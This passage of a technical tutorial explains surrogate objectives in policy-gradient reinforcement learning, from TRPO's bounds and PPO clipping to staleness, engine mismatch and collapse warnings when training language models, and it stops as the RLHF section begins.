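First-order agreement follows from the product rule. The derivative of the sum in the identity has two parts, one from the change in visits and one from the change in action probabilities. The first part multiplies the change in each state's visits by the expected advantage there, which is zero at π′ = π. The second part is the gradient of L. Intuitively, an advantage includes all the later consequences of one changed action, so the surrogate leaves out only how several changes interact.

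### An agent that must go and then stop

Suppose an agent earns 1 if it goes at the first step and stops at the second, and 0 otherwise. Stopping at the first step ends the attempt. The agent cannot tell the two steps apart, so it goes with the same probability p at both, and its expected return is p(1 − p). The best choice is p = 0.5, for an expected return of 0.25.

If the old policy has p = 0.3, it returns 0.21, and an agent that has reached the second step earns 0.7 on average. Going at the first step therefore has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, and stopping there has an advantage of −0.21. At the second step, the advantages are 0.3 for stopping and −0.7 for going. The old policy reaches the second step 30% of the time, so the surrogate is

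L(p) = 0.21 + [0.49p − 0.21(1 − p)] + 0.3 · [0.3(1 − p) − 0.7p] = 0.09 + 0.4p.

This is the tangent to p(1 − p) at p = 0.3.

| New p | Surrogate | True return | Actual change / predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | – |
| 0.36 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.75 |

At p = 1, the agent gains 0.49 at the first step and loses 0.7 at the second. The surrogate weights that loss by only 0.3, the old policy's probability of reaching the second step, but the new policy always reaches it. The surrogate's error is exactly (p − 0.3)², the square of the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities.

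The surrogate can also underestimate the true return. If the agent could tell the steps apart, it could always go at the first and stop at the second. The surrogate estimate of this policy's return would be 0.79, while the true return is 1. The identity guarantees an improvement because the new policy's expected advantage is positive in both states.

A correct gradient doesn't guarantee fast progress, because it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. In a two-state example, Kakade and Langford followed the exact gradient in tiny steps. As the agent learned to collect rewards in one state, the share of time it spent in the other fell from 20% to as little as one in ten million, and improvement stalled for a very long time.

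### A lower bound with a very large constant

To control the error, Kakade and Langford proposed a new policy that follows a better candidate with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. If rewards and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate's advantage averaged over the states the old policy visits is 𝔸, then α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4 guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8. With γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the candidate chooses one action in 4,000 on average, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

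Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies:

η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KLmax, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage, and KLmax is the largest KL divergence of the old policy from the new one in any state. One of the paper's proofs runs both policies on the same random numbers, so they choose different actions with probability at most α at each step, where α is the largest total variation distance in any state. The policies visit the same states until their actions first differ, and the surrogate accounts correctly for a single difference. An error requires at least two differences, so the bound on it is proportional to α², which is never more than KLmax.

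The right-hand side equals η at the old policy, so maximising it could never lower the return, as with the bounds in the last section. However, at γ = 0.99 the constant C is 39,600ε. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2αε per step, or 200αε in total. Since α is at most √(KLmax/2), the penalty exceeds any possible gain once KLmax is above about 0.000013 nats. The paper's experiments allowed an average of 0.01 nats, almost 800 times as much.

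The practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), therefore drops the constant and maximises L subject to a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues chose a limit because no single smaller penalty worked well across problems. They also limited the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, since a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. On a pole-balancing task small enough to test both, the version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly than the version that limited the average.

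*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case guarantee for limits on the average. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives such bounds in a form where the return can fall short of the surrogate's prediction by at most 2ξγ/(1 − γ)² · √(δ/2), where ξ is the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,400ξ. But the identity alone limits any fall to 100ξ, so the guarantee adds nothing at these settings.

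The case for TRPO is therefore mainly empirical. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk with TRPO, but never learned to hop or walk forward with an otherwise similar method that used a fixed penalty instead of the KL limit. Each TRPO update finds a step using a linear approximation to L and a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, then shortens the step until L itself improves and the KL limit holds. Without this check, some steps caused a catastrophic loss of performance. However, the check compares the surrogate only with its own approximation and never measures the new policy's return, so TRPO uses a trust region without a ratio test.

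### Clipping in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a method as reliable as TRPO that needed only ordinary gradient steps. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes several passes over each batch of data and changes the objective instead of adding a constraint. If r is a sample's importance ratio and Â its estimated advantage, the sample contributes

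min(r · Â, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Â),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and c is usually 0.2. This gives the following incentives:

| Ratio | Good action (Â > 0) | Bad action (Â < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raise its probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raise its probability | Lower its probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Lower its probability |

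All ratios start at 1, where clipping has no effect, so the clipped objective keeps the first-order agreement.

In the go-then-stop example, the gain from going at the first step stops growing at p = 0.36, where the ratio for going reaches 1.2. The losses at the second step keep growing, so the clipped objective peaks at 0.36 instead of 1. If the agent moves to the peak each time and collects new data, p goes to 0.36, 0.43 and then 0.52, where the return is almost 0.25. In later rounds, p moves back and forth around 0.5.

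Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, mainly because the score on one task was far below the random policy's. With clipping, the average was 0.82 at c = 0.2, 0.76 at c = 0.1 and 0.70 at c = 0.3. With a penalty on the KL divergence instead, it was between 0.62 and 0.74.

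### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the clipping range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that it limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. If every ratio did stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance between the old and new policies would be at most 0.1 in each state.

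Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that clipping does not change the first gradient step on each batch. The length of that step depends on the optimiser and the slope. In the go-then-stop example the slope is 0.4, so a learning rate of 1.5 would move p from 0.3 to 0.9, past the clipped surrogate's peak at 0.36, and the return would fall to 0.09.

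After such a step, there may be no gradient to bring the policy back. Suppose a batch contains three attempts and the agent stops at the first step in all of them, which happens 34% of the time at p = 0.3. Every sample then pushes the policy towards going more often, and the clipped objective is flat for all p above 0.44. If a step takes p to 0.9, it stays there until the next batch. Xie and colleagues identify this lack of a corrective gradient as the main flaw of clipping.

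*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that clipping also leaves unsampled actions unconstrained. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy could keep the first at 0.5, raise the second to almost 0.5 and lower the third to one in a million. The first action's probability ratio would still be 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one would be 2.3 nats, and it would grow without limit as the third probability approached zero. Xie and colleagues quote a general version of this result, which Wang and others proved in 2020, but add that it concerns a single sample and is less typical of large batches. They also cite measured ratios as high as 40.

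Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human-shaped body learns to move. The largest ratio in PPO's updates consistently exceeded the limit, but the average KL divergence stayed about as small as TRPO's. The small divergence makes exceeding the limit less worrying, because the guarantees depend on how far the whole policy moves and not on a few extreme samples.

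They then tested how much clipping contributes to PPO's results. The standard PPO code contains many details that the paper barely mentions, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. The table shows average rewards with and without these details, for at least 80 agents per entry.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
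| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with them but without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The unclipped version did better on all three tasks than clipping without the extra details, which seems to contradict the score of −0.39 from 2017. The settings probably explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and settled on learning rates five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO, while the 2017 comparison used the same learning rate for every variant. Smaller steps can keep a policy near its reference point without clipping.

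More recent work generally adds a direct limit or changes the shape of the objective. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) relies on a KL limit to keep the surrogate meaningful over several passes through the data, and treats clipping as a source of bias to be controlled. Xie and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty, so each sample contributes

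r · Â − |Â|/(2c) · (r − 1)².

This expression peaks at r = 1 + c for a good action and r = 1 − c for a bad one. Beyond the peak, the gradient reverses and pulls the ratio back. Xie and colleagues report better results than PPO, particularly with very deep networks.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until the ratio crosses the limit in the direction the advantage favours, and then takes whatever value cancels the sample's gradient. The two versions had indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks. The equivalence also shows the limitation that Xie and colleagues describe, since the penalty stops a sample from pushing its ratio further past the limit but doesn't pull the ratio back.

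Some theory supports clipping. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region, but that the clipped objective fits a framework called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement and convergence. However, that theory assumes that each update fully maximises the objective, and PPO takes only a limited number of noisy gradient steps.

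### Comparing the surrogate with the true reward

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how well the surrogate predicts the true reward during training. At several points in a Humanoid run, they moved the policy's parameters by different amounts along two directions, the algorithm's next step and a random one, and plotted the surrogate and the true reward over the resulting plane. Each update in these runs used about 2,000 state-action pairs, but they used a million per plotted point to estimate the true reward.

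Early in training, the surrogate and the reward had similar landscapes, and the update improved both. Later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with several orders of magnitude more samples per update. The surrogate then matched the reward much more closely for TRPO, but PPO's update direction still consistently led to lower reward.

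The TRPO result suggests that TRPO's mismatch came mostly from sampling noise rather than from ignoring the change in visited states. It also helps explain why the original TRPO experiments went well, since they used between 50,000 and a million simulation steps per update, roughly 25 to 500 times as many as this experiment did. PPO's mismatch must have another cause, which the experiment doesn't identify. PPO made ten passes over each batch and used clipping, and either could have caused the mismatch. Its code also rescaled and clipped the rewards, which the TRPO code did not, so PPO's surrogate was built from a somewhat different reward.

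To measure the noise, Ilyas and colleagues estimated a nearly exact gradient of the surrogate from ten million samples and compared it with estimates from smaller batches using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At 2,000 samples the similarity was low and fell further as training progressed, and in some cases it was zero or negative. The bound behind TRPO also assumes exact advantages, but the advantages were inaccurate because they depend on a second network that predicts values. On Walker2d, that network's predictions were off by about 50%.

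These results also show why a ratio test is difficult here. When Ilyas and colleagues estimated the true reward from as few samples as an update uses, the estimated landscape was so noisy that they could not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Measuring the actual improvement from one update would therefore take far more data than computing the update.

Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, also plotted both surfaces for PPO, with 200,000 samples per point, and found a "striking discrepancy" between them. This is weaker evidence than the Humanoid plots because they moved the parameters in two random directions rather than along an update, so the plots don't show whether actual training steps would have lowered the reward. PPO's full loss also includes the value network's error, which isn't meant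 to approximate the return.

### Why the agents still improved

The agents in these experiments kept improving despite the poor gradient estimates, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to know why. One plausible explanation is that small amounts of signal add up over many updates while independent errors partly cancel. If every update had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with a fixed true gradient, the sum of 100 updates would have a similarity of 0.71, and the sum of 1,000 would have a similarity of 0.95. But the true gradient changes as the policy learns, so the cancellation would be less complete.

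It also helps to rebuild the surrogate from new data. Both algorithms do this after each update, so an action that looked good because of a lucky sample gets a new estimate in the next batch. In the go-then-stop example, if the policy has moved to p = 0.9, most attempts in the next batch would fail at the second step. The surrogate built at this p has a slope of 1 − 2 · 0.9 = −0.8, which pushes p back down. This works only if the policy still tries the better action often enough to produce evidence for it. At p = 1, the agent would never stop, so its samples would contain no successful attempt to learn from.

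More accurate gradients may not be enough to speed up learning. Schneider and colleagues found that, on a reaching task, the best-performing ways of controlling the robot had less accurate gradient estimates than the worst-performing one. They also found that training PPO with batches of 100,000 samples instead of the usual 64 did not always improve the results. They suggest that noise can help an agent escape shallow local optima, and that gradients are harder to estimate near an optimum, where the landscape is flat. A successful agent may therefore have poor gradient estimates partly because it has already learned the task well.

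## Language models trained on stale or mismatched samples

The policy-gradient surrogate leaves out how changes to several actions interact. The go-then-stop agent took at most two actions, but a language model may write thousands of tokens to solve one maths problem, and each token is an action.

Training a language model by reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. The inference engine, which is optimized for speed, holds a copy of the model and generates answers. The training engine recomputes the probability of each token in those answers, updates the parameters and sends the new ones to the inference engine. A checker gives each answer a single reward, usually 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one.

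A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, as the methods for diffusion models do, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO rewards the whole answer and gives every token in it the same advantage, but it applies PPO's clipped objective to each token separately.

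### Replacing a product with a sum

The true objective J is the average reward of the answers that the current policy π would write. The stored answers came from another policy, μ, so each one needs a weight, which is the product of its tokens' importance ratios:

J(π) = E[r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T · R].

Here R is the answer's reward, T is its number of tokens, and the average is over answers from μ. The formula is exact but hard to use, because the product varies enormously from answer to answer. The usual token-level objective has a sum in its place:

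E[(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) · R].

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this is a first-order approximation to the true objective. Write each ratio as 1 + dₜ. For two tokens, the product is

(1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) = 1 + d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂.

If the dₜ are small, their products are much smaller, and we can drop them. For T tokens this leaves 1 + Σdₜ, which differs from the sum of the ratios only by the constant T − 1, so the two objectives agree to first order at π = μ.

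The error comes from the dropped products, and an answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows what happens if every ratio is 1.01.

| Tokens | True weight | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 11 |

At 10 tokens, the 45 pairs add 0.0045, nearly the whole error. At 1,000 tokens, there are almost 500,000 pairs, and the products of three or more terms contribute far more than the pairs do.

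Ratios this consistent are unusual, because they average exactly 1 over tokens drawn from μ. If each ratio were 1.01 or 0.99 at random, the true weight of a 1,000-token answer would typically lie between 0.7 and 1.3, and the approximation would usually be within 0.05 of it. The approximation is least accurate when all the ratios in an answer move in the same direction. Training tends to move them together, because a correct answer's positive advantage pushes up the probability of all its tokens.

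### Mismatch and staleness

Zheng and colleagues split each importance ratio into two factors. Let π_old be the training engine's policy with the same parameters that the inference engine used to write the answer. Then

π/μ = (π_old/μ) × (π/π_old).

The factor π_old/μ measures the mismatch between the two engines, and π/π_old measures staleness, the change in the model since it wrote the answer.

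Mismatch exists even when the training and inference engines have identical parameters. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and the two engines add in different orders. Some inference engines also use 8-bit numbers (FP8) to save time, while training uses 16-bit ones (BF16).

Samples become stale because developers try to save time. Generating a batch takes as long as its longest answer, and adding more chips doesn't shorten that time. Developers therefore sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and make one update on each, so the model has already changed by the second update. Asynchronous systems keep generating answers while training continues, so one long answer may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

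Both problems are worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference or a small update can change the router's choice and make the output jump. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.9 under one engine and 0.001 under the other. If the inference engine gives it 0.001 and samples it, its ratio is 900. PPO's clipping doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, so in a wrong answer this token's gradient would be 900 times the usual size.

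Routing replay avoids these jumps by fixing the experts during the updates. One version, R2, reuses the experts that the training engine would have chosen before the first update, which reduces staleness. Another, R3, reuses the inference engine's choices, which reduces both staleness and mismatch. Fixing the experts biases the objective, however, because training improves a model with fixed experts while the deployed model chooses its own. R2 has no such bias in the first mini-batch, because the parameters haven't changed yet, but R3 has it in every mini-batch.

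### Remedies for fresh and reused samples

Zheng and colleagues tested these remedies on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 maths problems and evaluated it on 90 competition problems, combining FP8 inference with BF16 training to make the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 answers, and the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

When every update used fresh answers, the basic policy gradient with importance ratios was the most stable method and reached the highest accuracy. Because nothing is stale in this setting, the ratios correct only for mismatch. Without them, training soon collapsed. R3 clearly reduced the measured mismatch but didn't improve accuracy, and it didn't prevent the collapse when the ratios were missing. An earlier study had found that R3 helps on fresh samples. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the problem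 didn't appear in that study because its runs lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 inference.

The best method changed when Zheng and colleagues split each batch into two, four or eight mini-batches. Training now collapsed early if either clipping or routing replay was left out. R2 worked better than R3 with two mini-batches, but R3 worked better with four or eight, where runs with R2 eventually collapsed. The researchers suggest that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the samples are nearly fresh, but not when they are stale. This fits the results, although the experiments didn't measure the bias separately. Once training was stable, fresh and reused samples led to similar peak accuracy.

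They also found that dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, lowered accuracy. This division breaks the first-order agreement because it gives tokens in long answers less weight than the true gradient does. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, found the same division essential when they sampled one answer per prompt and subtracted the average reward of the whole batch. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, giving every token equal weight makes the negative updates outweigh the positive ones. In their experiment with equal weights, answers grew until nearly half hit the length limit. Subtracting an average for each prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did, may avoid this imbalance because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths.

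### Error bounds for long answers

Li and colleagues bound the gap between the change in the true objective and the surrogate's prediction. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any context, and δ the largest KL divergence. As in the bound behind TRPO, an error requires the policies to differ at least twice. At position t, the distributions of contexts they reach differ by at most (t − 1)ε, and the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2ε. The error at that position is at most twice the product of these limits, or 4ε²(t − 1). Summing over all T positions gives a bound of 2T(T − 1)ε², which is at most T(T − 1)δ by Pinsker's inequality.

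For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this classical bound is 1,677, although the reward is at most 1. Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds. One uses the fact that KL adds up along a sequence, so the distance between contexts grows with the square root of the position instead of linearly. Others use the divergence between the policies' distributions over whole answers, which may be much smaller than an estimate based on the worst token's divergence. The table assumes a whole-answer KL of K = 0.01, a whole-answer total variation distance of D = 0.05, and ε = 0.005 in the last row.

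| Bound | Formula | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| KL added up along the answer | (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | 35.0 |
| Whole-answer KL | 2T√(δK) | 8.2 |
| Whole-answer total variation | 4TεD | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long answers, but all of these values are too large to guarantee an improvement in practice. An update is certain to help only if its predicted gain exceeds the bound, and a predicted gain above 4.1 would be badly wrong because no real gain can exceed 1.

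At this length, the second bound is below 1 only if δ is below 0.000003. The last bound falls below 1 if D is at most 0.012 with the same ε, or if the answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens with the same ε and D. A bound just below 1 would still be of little use, because when D is 0.05, the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05. The bound is smaller than 0.05 only if 4Tε is below 1. At 4,096 tokens, ε would have to be below about 0.00006, some 80 times smaller than in the example.

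### Dropping whole answers

The bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Ignoring the gradient of a badly mismatched token leaves that divergence unchanged, and the token is still part of the context for every later token. Li and colleagues therefore propose trust region masking, which drops the whole answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The training engine can compute the divergence exactly if the inference engine has stored its probabilities for the full vocabulary.

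Masking doesn't secure the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach. If it did, the mask would never drop an answer, so a single dropped answer shows that the condition is false. The paper suggests using the share of accepted answers as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%. It also derives a guarantee that doesn't need the divergence condition, but this one subtracts the share of dropped answers from the guaranteed gain. Dropping 30% would reduce the guaranteed gain by 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

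There is better evidence that masking works in practice. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using different engines for inference and training. PPO's clipping made training less stable than importance ratios alone. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average over the answer. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but worked when combined. The 0.05 threshold is 500 times the δ used in the table of bounds, so these results support masking as a filter for bad gradients and not as a way to guarantee improvement.

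Limiting the worst token in an answer also penalises long answers. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, an answer of 1,000 tokens is kept 90% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens only 37%. Hu and colleagues avoid most of this length penalty by averaging over the answer. For each token, they calculate the divergence using only the probability of the sampled token and the total probability of all the others. This gives a lower bound on the full KL divergence and needs much less storage.

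Two training runs used the same measure and a threshold of 0.001 to filter data, but one dropped whole answers and the other dropped single tokens. The run that dropped whole answers was still stable after 2,160 updates, with 53.1% accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The run that dropped tokens reached 51.9% but then collapsed to 26.3% by update 1,237. Very little filtering may be enough, since a threshold of 0.003 removed only 0.13% of answers in a run that stayed stable for 4,000 updates.

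### Improving the policy that writes the answers

These remedies all treat the inference engine as a source of imperfect data for the policy in the training engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that this is the wrong objective, because users receive answers from the inference engine. If πₖ and μₖ are the two engines' policies after update k, the quantity to improve is

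J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ)] + [J(πₖ) − J(μₖ)].

The first term is the gap between the engines after the update, the second is the gain in the training engine, and the third is the gap between the engines before the update. Suppose an update raises the training policy's average reward from 0.50 to 0.53, which an algorithm that tracked only that policy would count as progress, but lowers the inference policy's from 0.49 to 0.48. The three terms are then −0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which sum to −0.01.

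Liang and colleagues' method has two steps. The first is an ordinary clipped update that also weights each token by π_old/μ, capped at 2. It targets the sum of the last two terms, which is the gain of the new training policy over the inference policy that generated the answers. The second step copies the new parameters to the inference engine, samples answers to validation problems and uses them to estimate the remaining term. If the estimate is too far below zero, the method restores the previous parameters and optimiser state.

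The estimate is minus the average of ρ · A over the validation answers. A is the answer's advantage within its group, and ρ is the geometric mean of its token probability ratios, with the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's. If the engines agree, every ρ is 1 and the estimate is zero, because the advantages in a group average to zero. Suppose a right answer has A = 1 and ρ = 1.002, and a wrong one has A = −1 and ρ = 0.999. The training engine then gives the right answer a higher probability than the inference engine does and the wrong answer a lower one, and the estimate is −0.0015. With a tolerance of 0.001, the method would reject the update.

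Liang and colleagues trained two small models with FP8 inference. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GRPO, dropping mismatched tokens | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.7% | 52.2% |
| Corrected update only | 65.4% | – |
| Acceptance test only | 62.8% | – |
| Corrected update and acceptance test | 66.7% | 54.0% |

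The full method beat the best alternative by only one to two points. Its stability is more convincing, because GRPO and both of its variants degraded or collapsed as training continued, while the full method did not. A control experiment showed that the test does more than slow training down. Training collapsed when Liang and colleagues rejected 67% of updates at random, but stayed stable when the test rejected 53.5%. Too strict a tolerance was also harmful. After about 280 steps, the method kept rejecting updates and learning stopped. The comparison didn't include dropping whole answers.

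Like the ratio test, the acceptance test can undo a step, but it compares the new inference policy only with the new training policy, not with the previous inference policy. An update that made the training and inference policies equally worse would pass, so Liang and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of improvement.

As with the simulated robots, measuring the improvement directly would take far too many samples. In experiments with *DORA* (2026), a system for asynchronous training, the success rate rose by about 0.11 percentage points per step. At a success rate near 50%, the inference engine would have to generate about 400,000 answers with each policy just to make the standard error of the comparison as small as that gain.

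In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also aim to improve the inference policy, but they train the model to reduce the mismatch itself. They subtract a penalty from each token's advantage, in proportion to the difference between the two engines' probabilities for that token. The penalty gets stronger while the average difference is above a tolerance and weaker while it is below. A constant penalty slowed early learning and led to lower final accuracy.

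With BF16 in both engines, the penalty raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 67.3% to 71.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 69.0% to 71.8% for a 30-billion-parameter one. With FP8 inference, the gains were 3.4 and 2.5 points. More than half of the 3.7-point gain came from AIME25, a set of 30 problems. The seven other settings tested scored 3 to 9 points lower on AIME25 than the reported one. All seven still had a higher average across the benchmarks than GRPO, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 3.7 points.

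### How stale the samples can be

Engineers usually measure staleness as lag, the number of updates since the model wrote an answer. How far the policy has moved in that time also depends on the size of the updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both lag and update size. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without extra correction for staleness, and copied new parameters to the inference engine every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

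| Updates between copies | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between copies. Every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with a product of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Further runs with the larger model narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. We would expect this if the surrogate fails beyond a certain distance, since each update moves each parameter by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the number of updates between copies therefore requires halving the learning rate.

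Among the runs that collapsed, the time until collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so a lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long at each rate. The agreement in the table is exact partly because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest copy, and copies may be 32 updates apart. They also ran most settings only once.

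These limits don't carry over to other algorithms. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Song and colleagues' runs used that learning rate and a similar average lag, but collapsed after 32 updates. Dropping mismatched answers can't explain most of this difference, because a run without that filter also lasted almost 5,900 updates, although its accuracy was only 30.6%. The two studies use different models, baselines and losses, and no experiment has shown which of these matters most.

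Hu and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at a lag of about 8. With R3 and a strict filter, training stayed stable for 1,450 updates, while with GRPO, accuracy dropped sharply twice at a lag of only 1. Versions without R3 were also still working at update 1,000, so routing replay isn't always necessary for stale samples. Zheng and colleagues may have needed it because they deliberately made the mismatch large.

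*DORA* reports almost no loss of quality when the lag is at most 3. Answers with a lag of 1 were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared when the comparison was between problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes, so a strict limit on lag would mostly remove answers to hard problems. The comparison measures how good the stale answers are, not how training on them affects the model, and a correct answer can still give a misleading gradient.

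*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tests the effect on training more directly by admitting only answers whose lag is within a chosen limit. Larger limits slowed early learning. The paper separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for the training engine. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting time without excluding long answers.

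### Warning signs before a collapse

The reward is a poor early warning because it can keep rising until shortly before the collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends four other measurements and reports that they usually change 30 to 100 steps earlier:

- The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, slides from about 0.4 towards 0.05 or less.
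- The spread of rewards within groups shrinks towards zero. If all answers to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and they provide no gradient.
- The KL divergence from a fixed reference model rises sharply.
- The size of the gradient rises sharply.

Entropy can fall or rise when training goes wrong. It fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues left out the importance ratios, but rose from 0.37 to 5.6 when Hu and colleagues dropped single tokens. An entropy alarm should therefore trigger on large changes in either direction.

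*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) compares entropy and gradient size with the mismatch between the engines, and finds that the mismatch is often the first to become abnormal. The mismatch is also easy to monitor, because the training engine already recomputes the token probabilities. But a low mismatch doesn't prove that a run is safe. R3 reduced the mismatch in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, yet the uncorrected run still collapsed.

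Answer length can also be informative. When Hu and colleagues gave every token equal weight, the average reward fell only from 0.43 to 0.40 over about 150 updates. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%.

Song and colleagues tested whether successive gradients point in similar directions, which could indicate that the model is drifting steadily away from the policy that generated its samples. In runs far beyond the stability boundary, the similarity was high for much of training. In runs close to the boundary, it first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse, too late to give much warning. Stable runs could also show high similarity at first, while the model was learning quickly.

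Some problems appear only in long runs. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the run without the filter stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, while the run with it kept improving.

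## Optimising against a learned reward model

The training runs in the last section used a checker that marked each final answer right or wrong. Nobody can write such a checker for most requests, such as summarising a report or giving tactful advice, so developers train the language model against a reward model fitted to human judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true objective is people's approval of the answers.

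### From comparisons to a score

People usually compare two answers to the same prompt instead of grading each one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts

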